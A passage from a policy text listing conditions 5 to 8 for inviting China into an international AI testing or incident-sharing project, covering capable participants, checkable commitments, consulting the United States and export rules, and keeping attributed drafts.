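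5. The Chinese participant can do the work and has a route to someone who can act on it. For a testing project that probably means an evaluator from CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory. For an incident channel it means a duty officer with access to the leadership.

6. China has agreed to do at least one thing at home that outsiders can check by a certain date. It might publish the results of an agreed test on a named Chinese model, including results that look bad.

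7. The members the project most depends on will stay. The host should ask the United States in particular before it invites China, and American companies should ask their lawyers whether export rules allow them to take part.

8. The project has an end date, and the host keeps every draft along with the name of whoever proposed each change. When China asks to join the next project, the members can then check whether it weakened the text and whether it did what it promised.
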